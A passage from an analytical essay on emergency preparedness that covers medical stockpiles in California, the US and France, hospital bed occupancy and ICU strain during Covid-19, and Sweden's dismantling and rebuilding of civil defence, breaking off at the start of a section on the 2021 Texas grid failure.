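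Storing and maintaining the supplies cost $4.1 million a year, and the hospitals cost another $1.7 million. In 2011, facing a $26 billion deficit, Governor Jerry Brown and the legislature cut the combined funding, which equaled about 0.02 percent of the deficit.

The hospitals had never treated anyone. The Los Angeles Times' *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011) called for the funding to be restored and warned that without upkeep the hospitals would be almost useless, because staff would need time to recalibrate the instruments and update the medicines. The state found money for one more year. In March 2013 the director of its emergency medical agency told a Senate hearing that there was no plan to maintain the hospitals after that, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier (2013). The state offered the supplies to counties and charities but gave them no money for storage.

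Mark DeSaulnier, who chaired the state Senate's budget subcommittee on health, told ABC7 News that people would die in a large earthquake without the hospitals, but he still did not expect the legislature to pay for them. Politicians short of money made this choice knowingly, and better information about the hospitals' value would probably not have changed it.

At $5.8 million a year, upkeep from 2011 to 2020 would have cost about $52 million. A usable reserve would have cost more, because N95s bought in 2006 would have expired long before 2020 and replacing 50 million masks is expensive. Ventilators last longer, so the case for keeping them is stronger.

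### France's two mask reserves

France built a far larger reserve than the United States and lost nearly all of it. The French Senate investigated the loss in 2020 and set out its findings in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020).

After avian influenza spread in 2005, the French government decided to stockpile a billion surgical masks, mainly for patients, and a billion FFP2 masks, the European equivalent of N95s, for exposed workers. By 2009 it had nearly reached those targets. It deliberately bought from French factories. Xavier Bertrand, then health minister, recalled his Chinese counterpart telling him that in an epidemic China would serve its own people first.

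The FFP2 masks went first. Their stock fell from 700 million in 2010 to 380 million in 2013 and 700,000 in 2016, because the health ministry destroyed expired masks and stopped buying new ones. Three decisions led to this:

- In 2011 the government's public health advisers recommended FFP2 masks only for workers at high risk. During the 2009 pandemic the state had distributed 180 million, and users had returned all but 48 million.
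- In 2012 the ministry put off new purchases until 2014, since it still had about 500 million.
- In 2013 the government's defence and security secretariat reminded employers that they were responsible for protecting their own staff.

The ministry never resumed buying. Officials later cited the 2011 and 2013 documents as the reason, but Deroche and colleagues reject that explanation. The 2011 document advised the state to keep both kinds of mask. The 2013 document was not binding, addressed mainly private employers, and let each employer decide whether a stock was worthwhile.

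The state also did not check whether employers had bought any masks. In February 2020 the ministry learned that hospitals in three regions had less than 15 days' supply. The state had saved money by making hospitals responsible for stocking masks, but much of the stock it was counting on did not exist.

France lost its stockpile of surgical masks suddenly. Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that there were 730 million when she arrived and 754 million when she left. The state had bought 613 million of them in 2005 and 2006, with no expiry date. A 2014 European standard set a new limit on bacteria in masks, but the ministry did not formally ask for tests until April 2017. The results came back in September 2018, and the masks failed.

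That left 99 million usable masks, of which 63 million would expire in 2019. The director general of health ordered 50 million more, and another 50 million if money allowed. The firm order was too small to replace the expiring masks, and the public health agency did not place it until July 2019. Agnès Buzyn, then health minister, learned of the shortage only in January 2020.

The ministry may have thrown away useful masks. Touraine pointed to tests in April 2020 in which the rejected masks still filtered almost as well as when new. By then the state had destroyed about 250 million of them. Hospitals could not use them as ordinary medical supplies, but the public could have worn them in a shortage.

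The state had bought most of its masks within two years and left them in storage, so it lost 80% of the stock after a single test result. In 2011, its advisers had proposed passing masks to hospitals before they expired and buying a steady supply of new ones. That would have left some newer masks in stock when the old ones failed.

Restoring the stock to a billion surgical masks in October 2018 would have cost €27 million, compared with €450 million during the crisis, according to the Sénat's *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (2020). On price alone, the purchase was worth making if the chance of needing the masks before they expired was above 27 ÷ 450, or 6%. If masks last five years and such a pandemic comes once in 50 years, the chance is about 10%. This calculation leaves out the cost of storage, which would raise the 6% threshold, and the harm to people who went without masks,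 which would lower it. It also covers only surgical masks, whereas by mid-June 2020 France had ordered 3.9 billion masks of all kinds for €2.8 billion.

Didier Houssin, director general of health from 2005 to 2011, told the inquiry that pandemic planning had been more or less abandoned for political and financial reasons, after critics said the government had done too much. Bertrand blamed short-term budgeting for the shrinking stockpile. Both men had helped build the reserve, so they had reason to blame their successors, but the small order of 2018 fits their account.

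### What happened after Covid-19

The United States again refilled its stockpile with emergency money. Congress provided nearly $9 billion, and by late November 2020 the stockpile held 142 million N95s, up from 24 million in January, according to WHYY's *A revamped Strategic National Stockpile still can’t match the pandemic’s latest surge*. The target was 300 million N95s. The stockpile also held 153,000 ventilators. It now belongs to another part of the health department, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR). ASPR does not publish its yearly review of the stock, so budgets have to serve as a guide to recent years.

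The stockpile's yearly budget was $745 million for 2020 and $965 million for 2023. The operating plan from ASPR (2026) shows $980 million for 2025 and $1 billion for 2026, about a third more than in 2020. Inflation accounts for much of the rise, but the budget has not fallen as it did after 2010. Congress passed the 2026 health budget on 3 February 2026, four months into the financial year (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

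Estimates of what the stockpile needs are less reliable. The Alliance for Biosecurity (2025), a lobby group, asked for $1,588 million for 2026, citing the same figure from the government's multi-year plan. ASPR told the auditors in 2023 that a projected need of $2.6 billion stood in "stark contrast" to that year's budget of $965 million. But the $2.6 billion was spread over five years, an average of $520 million a year, and covered only purchases of products that regulators had approved or soon would, so the comparison does not show a shortfall, although the stockpile may have one.

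ASPR has also tried to correct the weakness in the old purchasing rule by paying for American factories. By 2023 it had put $17 billion into more than 80 contracts for domestic production, including protective equipment. Most of the money came from temporary Covid-19 funds, and ASPR warned that continuing the investment would depend on Congress. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* is for $3.3 billion for the whole agency, $355 million less than in 2026. In the accompanying justification, ASPR (2026) says the request "maintains" the stockpile, so the cut may fall elsewhere.

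France's health ministry told the Senate that it again keeps FFP2 masks to support hospitals. Since August 2020 it has also had software for tracking hospitals' own stocks. California had bought 180 million N95s by late 2020, more than the federal stockpile held. The state has since used its pandemic supplies to respond to bird flu, and officials are watching the cost closely, according to KFF Health News' *As California Taps Pandemic Stockpile for Bird Flu, Officials Keep Close Eye*.

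The French government gave FFP2 masks a shelf life of five years. If American N95s last about as long, those in the federal stockpile in November 2020 would have needed replacing by the end of 2025. The US government bought them with emergency money, but it has to pay for their replacements from the ordinary budget, which also covers the anthrax and smallpox products that crowded out masks after 2009.

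## Why did hospitals cut spare beds, and what did it cost in 2020?

Many hospitals were short of both masks and intensive care beds in 2020, but for different reasons. Governments had let their mask stores run down. Hospitals had closed beds over several decades, largely because patients were going home sooner or getting care elsewhere, and the closures removed spare beds as well as ones in regular use.

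### Why hospitals need empty beds

Emergency patients arrive at random, so a hospital with just enough beds for an average day will often run out. Small units need to keep a larger share of their beds spare than large ones, because the number of patients needing a bed typically varies by about the square root of its average. A 20-bed ward that needs 17 beds on average and a 200-bed department that needs 170 are both 85% full on average. But a typical swing is about 4 beds in the ward and 13 in the department, so the ward's 3 spare beds would not cover even one typical swing, while the department's 30 would cover more than two.

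The Danish mathematician Agner Erlang developed queueing theory for telephone calls in the early twentieth century. It also gives the chance that a patient finds every hospital bed taken. *A New Approach for Understanding International Hospital Bed Numbers* applied one of Erlang's formulas to a group of 200 beds. The table compares those results with the same calculation for 20 beds.

| Share of patients turned away | Average occupancy, 200 beds | Average occupancy, 20 beds |
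|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 47% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% |
| 3% | 93% | 68% |

To turn away only one patient in a hundred, the large department needs about 20 empty beds on average. The small ward needs 8, which is 40% of its 20 beds. If the small ward ran 85% full, it would turn away about one patient in six.

Hospital managers often treat 85% bed occupancy as a safe limit everywhere. The figure comes from a 1999 simulation by Bagust, Place and Posnett of emergency admissions to a pool of 200 beds. Bain, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Myths of ideal hospital occupancy*, quote their conclusion that risks became discernible above about 85%, and that a hospital could expect regular shortages and periodic crises at 90% or more. Bain and colleagues argue that this applies only to the simulated system, and that the right occupancy depends partly on the cost of turning a patient away compared with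 the cost of keeping a bed empty, the same comparison as in the newsvendor problem. *A Model to Compare International Hospital Bed Numbers* adds that the simulation had very little seasonal variation, and that intensive care, maternity and children's units need occupancy far below 85%.

The Strategy Unit (2024), an analysis team in England's National Health Service (NHS), gives the example of a children's unit in Greater Manchester with 34 beds. On average 54% of the beds were full, which looks wasteful, but the chance that every bed was full was 0.1%. Cutting the unit to 22 beds would raise average occupancy to 85% and the chance that every bed was full to 34%.

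Merging small units reduces the number of spare beds they need. Norway has set up more than 200 small municipal units for less serious cases that would otherwise go to hospital, and critics complained that many of the beds were empty. Kakad, Utley and Dahl (2023), in *Using stochastic simulation modelling to study occupancy levels*, estimated that mergers could cut the number of beds by up to 20%. But some patients would have to travel further.

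### Where England's beds went

The number of NHS hospital beds in England fell from 299,400 in 1987/88 to 141,000 in 2019/20, according to *NHS hospital bed numbers* (Ewbank, Thompson and McKenna, 2017, later updated by colleagues). The population grew over that time, and beds per 1,000 people fell from about 6.3 to 2.5.

Many of the lost beds would have been of little use in an emergency. Beds for people with learning disabilities fell by 97% and mental health beds by 73%, as governments moved care out of institutions. Beds for the long-term care of older people fell by 61% between 1987/88 and 2009/10, while acute beds, which are for short-term treatment, fell by 21%. Day-only beds increased from about 2,000 to almost 12,800 by 2019/20, as surgeons learned to do more operations without an overnight stay. The share of planned cataract operations done as day surgery rose from 62% in 1996/97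 to 98% in 2013/14.

The average stay for patients admitted overnight fell from 8.4 days in 1998/99 to 4.5 days in 2019/20. A hospital that admits 100 patients a day fills 840 beds if they stay 8.4 days and 450 if they stay 4.5. This was a real gain, since the same ward could treat nearly twice as many people. Over 30 years, beds fell by about 1.4% a year while admissions rose by 2.1% a year (Morgan 2026, *Do we need more hospital beds?*).

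But the closures also left less room for a surge. The number of general and acute beds fell from 181,000 in 1987/88 to 101,000 in 2019/20. At 87% occupancy, about 23,500 beds would have been empty in the first year and 13,100 in the second. Occupancy also rose, from 87.1% in 2010/11 to 90.2% in 2019/20, which left only about 9,900 beds empty. On these figures, about three quarters of the fall in empty beds came from having fewer beds and one quarter from filling more of them. The split is rough because actual occupancy in 1987/88 may have been different from 87%.

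Shorter stays also make it harder for a hospital to free beds in a crisis. Patients who would once have spent their last few days recovering on a ward are already at home, and those still in hospital are sicker on average.

### Paying by the case

Many countries pay hospitals a fixed price per case, however long the patient stays. If each day in bed costs a hospital £400, sending a patient home two days earlier saves £800 and frees the bed for another patient who brings in money. An empty bed brings in nothing, so the hospital gains by filling or closing it.

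The hospital is worse off than a generator in an energy-only market, because the generator can charge more during a shortage. If the price per case stays the same in a crisis, the hospital cannot recover the cost of keeping a bed empty for years. It will keep a spare bed only if someone pays for the bed separately or the price per case is high enough to cover it.

This payment rule probably did not cause most of England's closures. Bed numbers were already falling in the 1970s, long before England adopted fixed prices in the 2000s. They fell by 18% in the four years after 1987/88 but by only 2% in the four years before the pandemic. The Strategy Unit attributes shorter stays more to doctors' decisions and medical innovation than to policy. The payment rule better explains why hospitals did not keep some of the freed beds in reserve.

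### England compared with other countries

Hospital beds per person have fallen in nearly all rich countries since 2013, according to the OECD's *Hospital beds and occupancy*, but levels still vary widely. The average was 4.2 beds per 1,000 people in 2023. *OECD Hospital Beds Per 1000 Population in 2023*, compiled from OECD data by the Ontario Health Coalition, a campaign group, lists 2.44 for the United Kingdom and 1.87 for Sweden. According to Eurostat, Germany is among the European Union countries with the most beds per person, and the EU average was 5.11 per 1,000.

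Hospitals can have fewer beds without having less spare capacity. Bed occupancy was lower in 2023 than in 2013 in almost every OECD country, and averaged 72%. Of the 29 countries with comparable figures, only Ireland and Canada were above 85%. England was at 92% in late 2022, so it seems to have been unusual in closing beds and keeping the rest nearly full.

Intensive care capacity varied even more. According to *Registered nurses' experiences of working in the intensive care unit*, a European comparison ranged from 4.2 to 29.2 beds per 100,000 people, and Sweden had 5.8, or 526 beds in total, before the pandemic. Only 207 of those offered the full range of monitoring and life support.

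### How hospitals found room

On 25 April 2020, 558 patients with Covid-19 were in intensive care in Sweden, more than the country's entire capacity the year before. *A comparison of COVID-19 epidemiological indicators in Sweden, Norway, Denmark, and Finland* (Yarmol-Matusiak, Cipriano and Stranges, 2021) reports that hospitals raised the number of beds from 743 to 1,131 during that month. *Hospital Staffing during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* reports that Ireland and the Netherlands also doubled their capacity, and France increased its own by 95%.

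Södersjukhuset, a hospital in Stockholm, went from 16 intensive care beds to 60, an increase that no sensible amount of everyday slack would have covered. Under the queueing formula, a 16-bed unit might keep six or seven beds empty to cope with random arrivals, but Södersjukhuset needed 44 more. Random ups and downs in arrivals partly cancel out, whereas an epidemic brings in many patients at once, so the speed of expansion mattered more than the number of empty beds at the start.

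Hospitals made most of the room for Covid patients by putting off other work. Nuffield Trust's *Hospital bed occupancy* reports that English hospitals discharged patients who were fit to leave and postponed non-urgent operations to free at least 30,000 general and acute beds. Average occupancy then fell to 76.8% in 2020/21, but almost a third of English hospitals filled every ventilator bed they had, including the extra ones, at some point in the first wave. Ordinary beds could not replace ventilator beds, and some beds could not be used because infected patients had to be kept apart from others.

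Time to prepare also helped. The first wave reached Västerås, west of Stockholm, two weeks after it reached the capital. The hospital there used the delay to turn a surgical recovery unit into a 14-bed intensive care unit for Covid-19, while cutting its general intensive care from eight beds to five, according to *Frailty and comorbidity in COVID-19 patients with and without ICU admission restrictions*.

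### Did strain on intensive care cost lives?

The most detailed evidence from England comes from Wilde, Mellan and colleagues (2021), in *The association between mechanical ventilator compatible bed occupancy and mortality risk*. They followed 7,133 adults with Covid-19 who entered intensive care at 89 hospital trusts between April and December 2020. For each patient, they looked up how full the trust's ventilator beds were on the day of admission, counting the extra beds hospitals had added.

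| Ventilator beds in use on day of admission | Patients | Died |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45% | 1,602 | 32.6% |
| 45% to 85% | 4,442 | 37.2% |
| Over 85% | 1,089 | 42.3% |

Adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity and existing illnesses hardly changed the pattern. The odds of death were 23% higher in the fullest units than in the middle group, and 17% lower in the emptiest. Risk rose steadily with occupancy, with no threshold below which it stayed flat. If crowding caused all of the difference, about 50 of the 461 deaths in the fullest group would have been avoided at the middle group's occupancy.

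Crowding may not have caused all of the harm. Units were fullest at the peak of the epidemic, when their patients may have been sicker in ways the records missed. The results held when Wilde and colleagues adjusted for the week of admission, which makes improving treatment a less likely explanation. They could not tell whether the harm came from a lack of beds or from a simultaneous shortage of something else, such as staff.

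Other countries' results mostly agree. *Case fatality inequalities of critically ill COVID-19 patients* reports that 29.3% of 14,513 intensive care patients in France died between March and May 2020. Death rates were higher in regions where Covid-19 patients had filled at least 75% of intensive care beds for more than ten days. Wilde and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found 42% higher mortality when hospitals were using surge beds, and a study of US veterans' hospitals that found a 94% higher risk of death when occupancy passed 75%. Smaller, earlier studies in Australia and Wales found no such link.

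Strain on intensive care probably raises patients' risk of death, but a well-run unit seems able to offset it. The Swedish region of Jönköping had only 13 intensive care beds for 360,000 people and the country's heaviest load of critically ill Covid-19 patients. *Low mortality rates among critically ill adults with COVID‐19* reports that their risk-adjusted death rate was still significantly lower than in the rest of Sweden.

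Sweden's shortage of beds does not explain its high death toll. By early July 2020, Covid-19 had killed 0.54 people per 1,000 in Sweden, compared with 0.05 in Norway. Yarmol-Matusiak and colleagues think looser early restrictions probably played a part. Care home residents accounted for 45% of Sweden's deaths, and extra intensive care beds would probably have saved few of them. The hospital studies, on the other hand, count only people who reached intensive care, so they miss anyone a crowded unit refused and anyone harmed by a postponed operation.

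### Nurses were harder to find than beds

The OECD concluded that staffing was a more pressing constraint in the pandemic than beds. Södersjukhuset kept one nurse for every one or two intensive care patients throughout, so its 44 extra beds, when full, needed between 92 and 185 more nurses, assuming a 40-hour week and no sickness or leave. But the proportion of nurses and doctors who specialised in intensive care fell at the peaks, according to *Comparing severe COVID-19 outcomes of first and second/third waves*.

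Intensive care staff in Stockholm moved to 12.5-hour shifts. *First Line Managers' Experiences of Shaping Organisational and Relational Preconditions* describes how hospitals also brought in nurses, physiotherapists and doctors from other departments, and even people with no medical training. Sweden was already short of specialist nurses before the pandemic. In the French study, patients were more likely to die in hospitals that had treated fewer intensive care patients in 2019, which suggests that experience matters.

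The government set up England's Nightingale hospitals in 2020 to take the overflow. In theory they could have held a very large number of patients, but Ewbank and colleagues note that very few of their beds had staff. Without staff, the other beds were not usable standby capacity.

### Occupancy since the pandemic

Most OECD countries had more intensive care beds in 2023 than before the pandemic, with an average of 17 per 100,000 people. Sweden had fewer than five. One national count put its pre-pandemic figure at 5.1, so Sweden does not seem to have kept its extra beds, although definitions differ.

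English hospitals are fuller than they were in 2019/20. England had 103,521 general and acute beds in late 2022, slightly more than before the pandemic. Patients occupied 91.5% of these beds between October and December 2025, according to Shelford Group's *Capacity & Beds*, which draws on the official quarterly return. Daily 8am counts show higher occupancy for adult beds. It was 95.7% in the week of 5 January 2026, according to NHS Providers (2026), and 94.9% in September, according to NHS England's *Ominous signs of winter pressure growing* (2026).

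On an average day that September, 13,647 adults in hospital were well enough to leave. That is about 13% of the 2022 bed total, so getting them home or into social care would lower occupancy more than most building programmes would. In November 2026, members of parliament asked the government to bring back a 92% occupancy target (Health and Social Care Committee, *MPs call for hospital bed occupancy target*, 2026). By the queueing formula, a pool of 200 beds at 92% occupancy would still turn away 1% to 3% of patients.

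### Would extra beds simply fill up?

Roemer's law, named after the American health researcher Milton Roemer, holds that hospitals tend to fill whatever beds they have, because doctors admit patients they would otherwise treat at home. If that were always true, adding beds would create no spare capacity. The OECD also warns that surplus beds can lead to overuse. Doctors do seem to respond to how many beds are free. *Associations between in-hospital bed occupancy and unplanned 72-h revisits* cites an earlier study in which emergency departments were less likely to admit patients when the hospital was full.

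The law does not always hold. Hospitals in Hungary and much of central and eastern Europe have low occupancy, and Norway's small units had empty beds despite the pressure on its hospitals. Where extra beds do fill, patients with little need of them are the easiest to send home, so a hospital full of such patients can make room for a surge faster than one full of very sick people. It also already employs nurses for those beds. This reserve is expensive, because somebody pays for the unnecessary care every year.

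Training ward nurses to help in intensive care avoids most of this cost. The nurses have ordinary work to do in calm periods, and training them adds no beds for doctors to fill. They would still need regular practice in intensive care, and the hospital would have to cover their wards while they were away.

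## How did the Nordic countries dismantle civil defence, and what does rebuilding take?

Sweden once kept about fifty field hospitals, but it had cut them to two long before its intensive care units filled up in April 2020, according to *Rebuilding Sweden's crisis preparedness* (Hägglund, 2020). Sweden cut them because its government decided to wind up most of its civil defence within a few years, whereas England lost hospital beds gradually as patients' stays became shorter. Since 2015 Sweden has been trying to rebuild its civil defence, so the speed of dismantling can be compared with the speed of rebuilding.

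### A country organised for war

Sweden stayed out of military alliances during the Cold War and planned to defend itself. The two world wars had shown that modern war strikes civilians and the economy as well as armies, so Sweden adopted total defence. In the 1950s it had the world's fourth-largest air force and large stores of food, oil products and cash. At its height the system involved up to 2.8 million people, according to Länsstyrelsen, a Swedish county administrative board. That was roughly a third of the population.

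*Civil Defence in Europe* (Edwards, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, describes three civilian parts of defence. One protected people with shelters, sirens and rescue services, another secured supplies, and a third kept up the public's will to resist. The state contracted many firms, large and small, to keep making particular goods in wartime or to switch to others, and it expected business leaders to take senior posts in wartime agencies. Much of this standby capacity therefore consisted of agreements and of people who knew what they would do if war came.

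Cold War civil defence probably fell short of the claim by one veteran, quoted in *In from the Cold* (Adamson and Moyer, 2024), that "we had everything". Agencies persistently struggled to coordinate, and many Cold War reforms tried to fix this. In the 1980s the state also began encouraging planners to consider defence needs in new building projects, but the scheme had little practical effect, and the state dropped it in the 1990s.

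### A few years to take it apart

In a series of defence bills between 1999 and 2004, the Swedish government judged that an armed attack was unlikely in the next ten years. It replaced plans for defending Swedish territory with forces for missions abroad, and refocused civil preparedness on accidents and disasters. It also judged that being in the European Union's common market reduced the need for national capacity. If no invasion was coming and Sweden could buy from its neighbours, the stockpiles seemed an unnecessary expense.

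In 2004 the Swedish government phased out its emergency stocks of food, medicine, oil and other goods by selling them, giving them away or destroying them. It sold, demolished or sealed off storage sites. Hägglund reports that 7.3 million protective masks were burned. That was enough for about four in five Swedes, which suggests they were mostly gas masks for civilians, not the disposable masks hospitals needed in 2020. The loss of the field hospitals probably mattered more in the pandemic.

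Sweden kept some oil stocks because an international energy agreement and EU rules oblige it to hold a minimum. Parliament could not abolish these stocks without breaking a commitment to other countries.

The number of trained people fell more slowly. Sweden last trained civil conscripts, who do wartime service outside the armed forces, in 2008, according to Edstam (2023), in *Krigsorganisation, krigsplacering och civilplikt*, a presentation for the civil contingencies agency. Military service became voluntary in 2010. Sweden has built no new shelters since 2002. Edwards and colleagues conclude that it "all but abolished" civil defence and kept only the legal framework, which costs almost nothing to maintain.

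Some civil defence duties lapsed because nobody took them over. Until 2009 a state pharmacy monopoly was responsible for supplying medicine throughout Sweden. When the government ended the monopoly, no other organisation took on that national responsibility, and each of the country's 21 health regions made its own arrangements. This kind of loss is harder to notice than the burning of stockpiled masks.

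Sweden's reliance on neighbours failed in spring 2020, when France and Germany stopped exports of goods needed to treat and prevent Covid-19. Hägglund writes that Sweden had not prepared for EU states to do this. The American plan to buy masks commercially in a pandemic had the same weakness. Adamson and Moyer think the lack of stored medical equipment made Sweden's first wave worse, but do not estimate by how much.

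### What Sweden has rebuilt since 2015

After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the Swedish government decided in April 2015 to resume planning for total defence. Progress was slow, according to *Den statliga styrningen av det civila försvarets uppbyggnad* (2025), a report by Riksrevisionen, the national audit office. Civil defence had no earmarked money until 2018, and serious work began only in 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Sweden gave civil defence a new structure.

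The later figures below come from two Swedish Ministry of Defence publications, a chart in *Återuppbyggnaden av det civila försvaret* (2024) and *New package for stronger civil defence*. The 2018 figure comes from Riksrevisionen and may not cover exactly the same spending.

| Year | Money for civil defence (SEK billion) |
|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | None earmarked |
| 2018 | Just over 0.4 |
| 2021 | 1.4 |
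| 2022 | 2.7 |
| 2024 | 5.9 |
| 2028, as planned in October 2024 | 15 |
| 2028, as planned in the 2026 budget | 19.4 |

Sweden's *Defence Resolution 2025-2030* (Government Offices of Sweden) adds more than SEK 37.5 billion (about $4 billion) for civil defence and more than SEK 170 billion for the military. The 2026 budget proposed about SEK 12 billion more for civil defence over three years. That includes SEK 1.8 billion to rebuild emergency food stocks, which Sweden gave up 22 years earlier. The new stocks would be mainly grain and the supplies farmers need to grow food.

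The parties in parliament have also agreed to borrow up to SEK 300 billion for defence by 2034. Up to SEK 50 billion of this may go to infrastructure and to stocks of food, medicine and fuel, but about SEK 30 billion seems to be meant for transport infrastructure, which would leave at most about SEK 20 billion for stocks.

Sweden's goal has become more demanding since rebuilding began. In 2013 the supreme commander of the armed forces estimated that the country could hold out for about a week against an attack. Försvarsberedningen (2017), the cross-party defence commission that advises the government, warned that foreign help might take a fairly long time to arrive. It wanted Sweden to plan for three months of severe disruption, partly at war.

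The same body, which publishes in English as the Swedish Defence Commission (2026), reviewed progress in June 2026. It concluded that civil defence had grown stronger but that the build-up was not yet sufficient. Several things were still missing:

- **Stocks and supply contracts.** A few sectors, such as health care and food, had taken first steps. Elsewhere there was little concrete capability.
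- **Rationing.** Legal and practical questions about how to ration goods still needed quick answers.
- **Repair.** Sweden cannot protect all of its critical infrastructure, so it needs the means to repair damage quickly, and these were too weak.
- **Authority.** The agencies meant to coordinate civil defence needed stronger powers to set priorities, and several essential services did not belong to any preparedness sector.
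- **Staff.** Sweden needed clearer rules for cases where two organisations want the same person in wartime, and possibly civil conscription in more sectors.

### Why rebuilding takes longer

Comparing eleven years of rebuilding with about five of dismantling overstates the practical difficulty, because for the first seven years the Swedish government provided little money and unclear instructions. Measured from 2022, rebuilding has taken about four years so far. The goal has also risen, so Sweden could restore everything it had in 1999 and still fall short.

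Some parts of rebuilding still take many years, even with money and political will. The clearest example is a military one, the regiment that Parliament decided to re-establish at Falun, in central Sweden. It was due to reach full capacity between 2026 and 2030. The Defence Commission now expects it to do so after 2035, more than 15 years after the decision, and calls the delay unacceptable.

A government can close a site with a decision and perhaps a buyer, but opening one takes land, environmental permits, a design, builders and equipment. Many of these steps can't start until the previous one is finished. The Commission wants officials to plan, buy and prepare the ground at the same time. Security checks on suppliers and staff add delay in both civil and military defence.

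Trained people are also hard to replace. Edstam describes a two-step restart of civil conscription, which begins with people who are already trained and then revives the training system. The government planned to start in 2024 with about 300 people who had experience in the emergency services. This shortcut works less well each year because trained people retire and lose their skills, and after a long enough gap a country has to train instructors before it can train anyone else. An official who was 45 and experienced in war planning in 2000 was 60 when planning resumed in 2015, and 67 when serious work began in 2022.

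Sweden kept its legal powers for civil defence, but they became partly obsolete as the economy changed. The country has since privatised much of its telecommunications, energy supply and railways. Many firms now depend on suppliers abroad and operate under EU competition law, so the state cannot simply sign the old contracts again. A public inquiry has proposed new supply contracts that combine voluntary and compulsory terms in a way EU law would allow.

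Coordination may be the slowest part of rebuilding. Each agency could cut its own work without waiting for the others, but rebuilding requires agencies, local governments and firms to fit their plans together. A hospital's plan is of limited use if the power company has none. Riksrevisionen found that until 2022 most agencies had concentrated on their own organisations, and that structured talks with business often began only near the end of the 2015–2024 period it examined. Some agencies received money for one year and lost it the next, which made lasting commitments difficult.

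Agencies' self-interest adds to this. Hägglund notes that no agency is eager to hand responsibilities to another and lose part of its budget. In 2022 the government grouped agencies into sectors such as energy, transport and food, and created a regional chain of coordination. Edwards and colleagues write that much about how the two structures fit together is still unsettled.

Sweden had something to build on. Peacetime crisis planning had grown while war planning was dormant, and Riksrevisionen thinks some of its structures could also serve civil defence. In 2024 Sweden still had about 67,000 shelters, with room for seven million people, although many had fallen into disuse. A neglected shelter is usually quicker to repair than to replace, so it matters a lot whether a government stops maintaining a reserve or gets rid of it.

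### Norway, Denmark and the rest of Europe

Norway also ran down its health preparedness after the Cold War, but the state still had old stores of medical supplies. Sundar reports in *Helseberedskap klar for museum* that the Norwegian health regulator found these offered no real security against current risks and were best suited to a museum. Neither country could rely on its stocks in an emergency, because Sweden had disposed of them and Norway had let them go out of date. Norway did keep buildings and stores that it could have refilled, though, if they were still suitable.

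Denmark offers less evidence about how civil defence was dismantled, but it has recently made similar repairs. In 2024 it created a ministry for preparedness to centralise crisis coordination. In February 2026 it announced an emergency package of more than 1.2 billion kroner (about $200 million) for health care, local emergency services, telecommunications, energy, transport and Greenland. Denmark also kept its 1,078 emergency sirens and added mobile phone warnings in 2023. Adding a channel to an existing warning system is easier than introducing a whole new system.

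Most of Western Europe cut defence spending deeply after the Cold War, so Sweden's decision was unusual mainly for its thoroughness. Finland, which kept compulsory stocks and close ties with business, is the main Nordic exception. Edwards and colleagues describe Europe today as a "patchwork of resilience", in which most governments recognise the threat but struggle to fund and organise civil defence.

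NATO members, which have included Sweden since 2024, agreed in 2025 to spend up to 1.5% of national income on security-related purposes that include civil preparedness. This target may achieve less than it appears to because it is loosely defined. NATO defines military spending in more than 500 words but the 1.5% category in fewer than 20. Edwards and colleagues think many countries probably meet the target already, and warn that governments could count projects that add little to resilience, such as high-speed railways. Germany's €500 billion infrastructure fund mixes such projects with more relevant ones, paying for sports facilities as well as civil protection and energy networks.

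### Was the 2004 decision unreasonable?

Nobody attacked Sweden between 2004 and 2014, so the ten-year forecast was correct, and nobody has attacked since. Officials in 2004 had good reason to expect a quiet decade, because the Soviet Union had collapsed and Sweden had joined the EU. Money spent on wartime stores also could not be spent on hospitals or schools.

The assumption about EU trade was weaker. Around the same time, France was buying masks domestically in case China kept its own in an epidemic. Swedish officials might reasonably have trusted EU partners more than China, but the risk that a supplier would keep scarce goods at home was already known.

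Whether to scrap a reserve also depends on how long it would take to rebuild, not only on the forecast of peace. The danger is greatest when the threat has returned and the reserve has not yet been rebuilt. In an invented example, the chance of an attack is 0.1% a year in calm times and 2% a year once relations deteriorate. Eighteen calm years without a defence carry a total risk of about 1.8%. If rebuilding then takes five years, the risk over that period is about 10%, and if it takes ten years, about 18%. Most of the risk of scrapping a reserve can therefore lie in the rebuilding period, and a longer calm than expected does little to reduce it.

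This reasoning favours treating the parts of civil defence differently. A government can replace grain within a harvest or two if it still has storage and suppliers are still selling. It may need ten years or more to recover a site, a corps of instructors or a working network of agreements with firms. Sweden could have sold much of its grain and kept its sites, instructors and agreements, which would have shortened the dangerous period, perhaps at modest cost. Instead, it disposed of stocks and sites together and let the training lapse a few years later. This criticism of the 2004 decision is reasonable even given what officials knew then, because it does not depend on foreseeing a Russian invasion of Ukraine.

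Sweden's decisions after 2008 are harder to defend. That year its Defence Commission wrote that Sweden should judge Russia by its conduct towards former Soviet states. Two months later, Russia invaded Georgia. By that test the outlook had worsened, but the government made military service voluntary in 2010 and did not resume war planning until 2015. If it had started rebuilding in 2008 with the money it found in 2022, it would have gained fourteen years.

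The Defence Commission's 2026 report recommends that Sweden keep a sufficient national defence even through long periods that seem safe, because the country cannot adequately restore one after the danger has arrived. All the parties accept this while there is a war in Europe. Their agreement will be tested in the first budget after ten quiet years, when the new grain stocks are due for replacement.

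## Why did the Texas grid fail in 2021, and does paying for reserve power work?

Unlike Sweden, which deliberately disposed of its reserves, Texas appeared to still have its reserve when it needed it. For the winter of 2020/21, planners expected the state's main grid to have about 50% more generating capacity than peak demand would require. But in February 2021, a freeze disabled so many plants that more than 4.5 million people lost power.

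### How planners choose a reserve margin

American planners usually aim for a grid that runs short of power about once in ten years. They simulate many possible years of weather, demand and breakdowns, and add capacity to the model until shortages are that rare. The result is the target reserve margin. For the Texas grid, which the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) operates, the reference level was 13.8%.

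This standard sets how often shortages may happen but doesn't account for their cost. Economists prefer to start from the value of lost load, which is what a unit of electricity is worth to customers who would otherwise go without it. They can then test another megawatt like any other standby unit, counting its yearly benefit as the value of lost load times the hours of shortage it would prevent.

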